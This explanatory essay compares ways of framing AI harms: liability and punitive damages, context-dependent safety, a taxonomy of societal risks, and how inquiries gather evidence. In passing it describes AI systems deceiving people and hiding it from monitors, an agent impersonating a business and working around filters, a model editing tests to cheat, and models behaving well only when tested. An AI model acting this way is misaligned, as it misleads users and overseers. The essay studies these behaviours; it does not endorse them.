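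A jury might find that deploying such a system had also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. Weil would have the court add 0.2% of that cost, or $2 billion, as punitive damages on top of compensation. Each participant would get another $20 million. The company would pay for the risk of a catastrophe because nobody could make it pay after one happened.

Weil admits that current law is an obstacle. American courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they dislike awards that are a high multiple of the compensation, which in this case would be 200. Juries would also have to estimate the chance of something unprecedented. He replies that a regulator writing safety rules has to make the same estimate with less information, since the jury can study how the system failed.

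Under that reply, the amount a company owes depends on why its system behaved as it did. If the system had misread a spreadsheet and sent invitations to the wrong people, the participants' injuries would be weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe. If it had deceived people to reach its goal and hidden this from its monitor, a more capable version might do much worse. To ask for $2 billion, the participants' lawyers would have to describe what the system was trying to do.

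Weil concedes, in a discussion below his summary of the proposal, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that it would work poorly if small accidents seldom came before large ones. He also accepts that companies might prevent the small accidents without making the large ones much less likely. For instance, a developer could train its systems never to lie in clinical trials, which would remove the warning but not the tendency to lie. To guard against this, he would allow punitive damages only where the cheapest ways of preventing the small accident would also have reduced the larger risk.

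He also wants legislators to require insurance, in amounts that rise with a system's dangerous abilities, so that a developer would have to convince a cautious insurer before deploying anything. Because ordinary insurers can't cover the most extreme losses, *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) suggests adding catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. The bonds would raise the amount a company could pay, though not to a trillion dollars. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld, 2026) warns that strict liability could hurt potential victims if it made their insurance against injury much more expensive and added little safety.

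### What a study of the model cannot find

The agency framing also leaves out context, which can make the same behaviour harmless in one place and dangerous in another. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, give the example of phishing, in which criminals send emails that lure people to a harmful web page. A typical phishing email mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to click on a link, as many honest emails do. The email is malicious because of the page behind the link, which is never shown to the model that wrote the email.

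An engineer who studied why the model wrote the email would find that it did so because a user asked for a persuasive message. She could train the model to refuse, but it would then refuse to help with marketing too. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend putting most defences elsewhere, such as in programs that scan incoming email and lists of known harmful addresses. They think the belief that safety is a property of the model has lasted partly because it would be convenient if true. Companies could then certify a model before release and would be liable only if the certificate was wrong.

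Engineers in older industries already work this way. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) says that these engineers assess a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. Research on the most advanced AI usually examines the model apart from any application. In the invented hospital from the first section, the chatbot was safe enough on adult wards, where every chart used kilograms. Nobody could have learned from the model alone that a nurse on the children's ward would type a weight in pounds. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* adds that people outside the companies that develop the models often have the knowledge needed to prevent such harms. In the hospital, that person was the chief pharmacist, who had asked for a second trial.

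The reply *AI safety is sometimes a model property* accepts much of this but objects to the blanket statement. Its author thinks some precautions belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that choosing between them takes skill. Narayanan and Kapoor had allowed for something similar, since they were writing mainly about misuse and thought their argument applied less strongly to accidents and reward hacking.

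It applies much less strongly to the florist's agent. The model that wrote the phishing email lacked the information that would have shown the email was harmful. But when the florist's agent signed as a pharmacy, it already had the information that it was working for a florist. No filter or inspector had to supply that context, so training the agent not to do this would have been a sensible remedy.

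A model's tendencies also determine how reliable its safeguards must be. Suppose a regulator will tolerate one harm in 10,000 errands. If the agent writes a false email on 1 errand in 100, the filter can be down only 1% of the time. If better training reduces false emails to 1 errand in 1,000, the original filter, which is down 10% of the time, is good enough. Safeguards are also harder to build when the agent is looking for a way around them, as OpenAI found in July 2026.

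People still disagree about how far safeguards can make up for an AI's bad tendencies. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to stay in control of AI. Their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, suggests that controlling AI will become a growing share of people's work. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, argues that control is not enough unless the systems are also aligned. The group, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI to improve itself until it is far more capable than people. If that happened, a filter designed by people would be a poor substitute for an AI with no tendency to cheat.

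### Sorting risks by whose actions led to them

Some researchers who work on the control problem have put people's decisions first. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classify the ways AI could harm a whole society by asking whose actions led to the harm, whether those people formed a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately. Stuart Russell is also the author of a well-known book on the control problem. The classification works like a series of yes-or-no questions about the technology's creators, and every harm ends up in one of six types:

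1. **Diffusion of responsibility:** no single group is primarily accountable for creating the technology.
2. **Bigger than expected:** one group created it, but didn't expect it to have a major effect on society.
3. **Worse than expected:** the creators expected a major effect, but no substantial risk.
4. **Wilful indifference:** they expected harm and went ahead, for profit or influence.
5. **Criminal weaponization:** creators who do not act for a state intend the harm.
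6. **State weaponization:** a state intends it.

In one of Critch and Russell's stories about the third type, a company's email assistant suggests replies and privately explains them. The company trains it on how often people send its suggestions. People send more of them when the assistant makes them nervous, so it learns to warn them that a friend might be jealous or offended. Over several years the public becomes anxious and distrustful. They stress that the company "did not design the harmful behavior; it was learned."

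Suppose that in the second year an employee shows the directors a survey of anxious users, and the directors keep the feature because it is popular. The assistant behaves exactly as before, but the harm now belongs to the fourth type. An engineer's account of the assistant would be the same in both years, so noticing the change requires asking what the directors knew and when.

A culprit is harder to find in the first type. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs from many companies reacted to one another and briefly took more than a trillion dollars off the value of American shares. Each firm could say that its program had worked normally. Critch and Russell conclude that some institution has to watch how such systems interact, because no single company may be responsible for doing so, or even able to see the problem. Creating this new duty is more useful than searching for somebody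 who had already failed in it.

The classification's questions are mostly about creators, so it has no obvious place for a careful developer whose customer is careless. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also points out that the classification doesn't cover whether people took part in causing the catastrophe itself, or how many did. Still, the classification shows that a person can take runaway AI seriously and begin by asking who did what.

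### What should count as safety?

In a 2023 article in *Science*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked AI safety researchers to study an AI system's risks in the context of the people and institutions around it. Lazar describes the article in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* as an argument against a narrow technical approach. He and Nelson wrote that digital technologies, left unchecked, serve power and profit at the expense of rights and democracy, and that "Making advanced AI safe means understanding and mitigating risks to those values, too."

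This is compatible with studying models. In November 2023 Lazar helped run a workshop that brought AI safety researchers together with people who study fairness and accountability. Stanford HAI (2024), one of the hosts, reports that he called for combining deep technical work with an equally strong understanding of society. For the florist's agent, that would mean finding out both why it impersonates people and why the booking service tolerated a filter that was so often broken.

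*The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that preventing extinction and making bank loans fair need different names, because "it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently". Yudkowsky also suspected that some people were widening the term "AI safety" to stop work on preventing extinction. Nelson replied that "safety" had always had a broad meaning and that the British government had tried to narrow it.

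Yudkowsky is right that extinction and unfair loans are different problems, and an expert on one may know nothing about the other. But that isn't a reason to avoid studying a single harm from both sides. An engineer who studies only the agent and an inspector who visits only the booking service could each miss that both go wrong on busy Saturdays. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) proposes judging every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits, without arbitrary divisions between kinds of work. By that standard, a researcher would compare retraining the agent with repairing the filter by how much harm each prevents per dollar.

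The name "AI safety" matters mostly because public bodies get their budgets and duties under it. Albergotti compares AI safety to workplace safety, and doubts that workplace safety inspectors could also handle discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions. If a government asks one small institute to prevent both engineered pandemics and biased hiring, its staff will have to neglect some of that work.

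### Time and evidence

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that people can worry about two kinds of harm at once, but two kinds of work can still compete for an investigator's time. Suppose a single investigator has ten working days to look into the false emails. Reading the agent's records would take nine days, and interviewing the staff who trained it and ran the filter would take another nine. She would have to choose one task or do both badly.

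An investigator deciding where to start might ask which evidence will last. If she copies the records on the first day, she can read them months later, whereas employees forget, leave, or agree on a story. That is a reason to interview them first. But if the agent is still making bookings, she may first need to find out what it is likely to do next. An inquiry with enough staff could do both at once, so its size can matter more than the terms its report uses.

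Evidence is a harder problem, because the company usually holds all of it. Højmark and colleagues tested internal OpenAI versions of o3, and OpenAI staff did most of the training for the study, so outsiders could not have started the project on their own. They could repeat the method on models that anyone can download, as part of the study did. Redwood Research had taught one of these models to cheat on coding tests by editing the tests. Swapping the grader's preference changed how often the original model used a certain coding style by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 86 points for the cheating version. That result supports the general finding but is not evidence of what OpenAI's managers knew.

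A company that controls the evidence can choose which question to help answer. An inquiry can then produce a good answer about the agent instead of one about the people responsible, as in the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in.

Efforts to hold developers responsible can also make it harder to learn how to control AI. If a developer's explanation of its model will help the other side in court, its lawyers will advise it to explain less. Other developers then learn less about a tendency that their own models may share. American law addresses a similar problem in aviation by barring the parties in a suit for damages from using the NTSB's conclusions as evidence. A separate trial decides who pays. An AI inquiry could work the same way, provided victims had another way to obtain the company's records.

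Sometimes a company doesn't have the evidence either. In another of Critch and Russell's stories, a firm's automated testing system finds that the firm gains users when its users create problems for one another. Worried employees bring in an outside auditor, but the system is so opaque that the auditor can't establish any wrongdoing, and the firm carries on. Better tools for explaining the system's behaviour would have helped the people trying to hold the firm to account.

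The firm has little reason to pay for such tools. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about tests for misuse. A developer that looked hard enough might discover that criminals could use its model for hacking and that it could not prevent this. It would then have to admit that it was releasing the model despite knowing the risk. Because the developer is better off not finding out, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that outsiders lead these tests.

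### A better model or a restrained company

The framings compete most directly over the remedy. A regulator who thinks a model's tendencies caused a harm may be satisfied with a better model, while one who thinks a reckless company caused it may want to limit what the company can release. A regulator can ask for both, but a company will often offer a better model as a reason not to limit its releases.

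Believing that the danger lies in people and institutions doesn't always lead to tougher rules for developers. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue against restricting which models companies may release. They think rivals would match any dangerous ability within months, so a restriction would delay the danger only briefly and could fail all at once. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening the likely targets of an attack. For example, governments could help hospitals and schools find flaws in their software and require laboratories that make DNA to screen their orders. They grant that restrictions are "morally satisfying", because the burden falls on the companies that create the risk.

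Under their plan, much of the burden would fall on the hospitals and schools, or on taxpayers. In their 2024 essay, they had acknowledged that such defences impose a great cost on the rest of society, and that developers morally ought to bear some of it. Resilience can be a good way to prevent a harm and still leave open who should pay for it.

People who think models have dangerous tendencies often have a reason to restrain the companies that build them. Højmark and colleagues warn that when developers train a model against bad behaviour, the model may only learn more about what the grader rewards. If so, a promise to retrain the model is weak reassurance. Weil, who prefers liability to detailed regulation, writes that nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, and that no rules could ensure their safety except a worldwide ban on systems above a certain level of capability.

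Suppose the developer of the florist's agent tells a regulator that it has retrained the agent and wants to start selling it again on Monday. The developer says that in its own tests, the agent now sends false emails on 1 errand in 1,000, down from 1 in 100. Independent testers would need three months to check whether the agent behaves as well when nothing suggests it is being tested. Thousands of small businesses would go without a useful product if the regulator waited, but if she agrees, she is relying on a figure that may be low only because the agent was being tested.

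She could reasonably let sales of an agent that books vans resume, as long as the developer reports every false email and pays for any damage those emails cause. If a system could cause harm that nobody could pay for, she should make the company wait.
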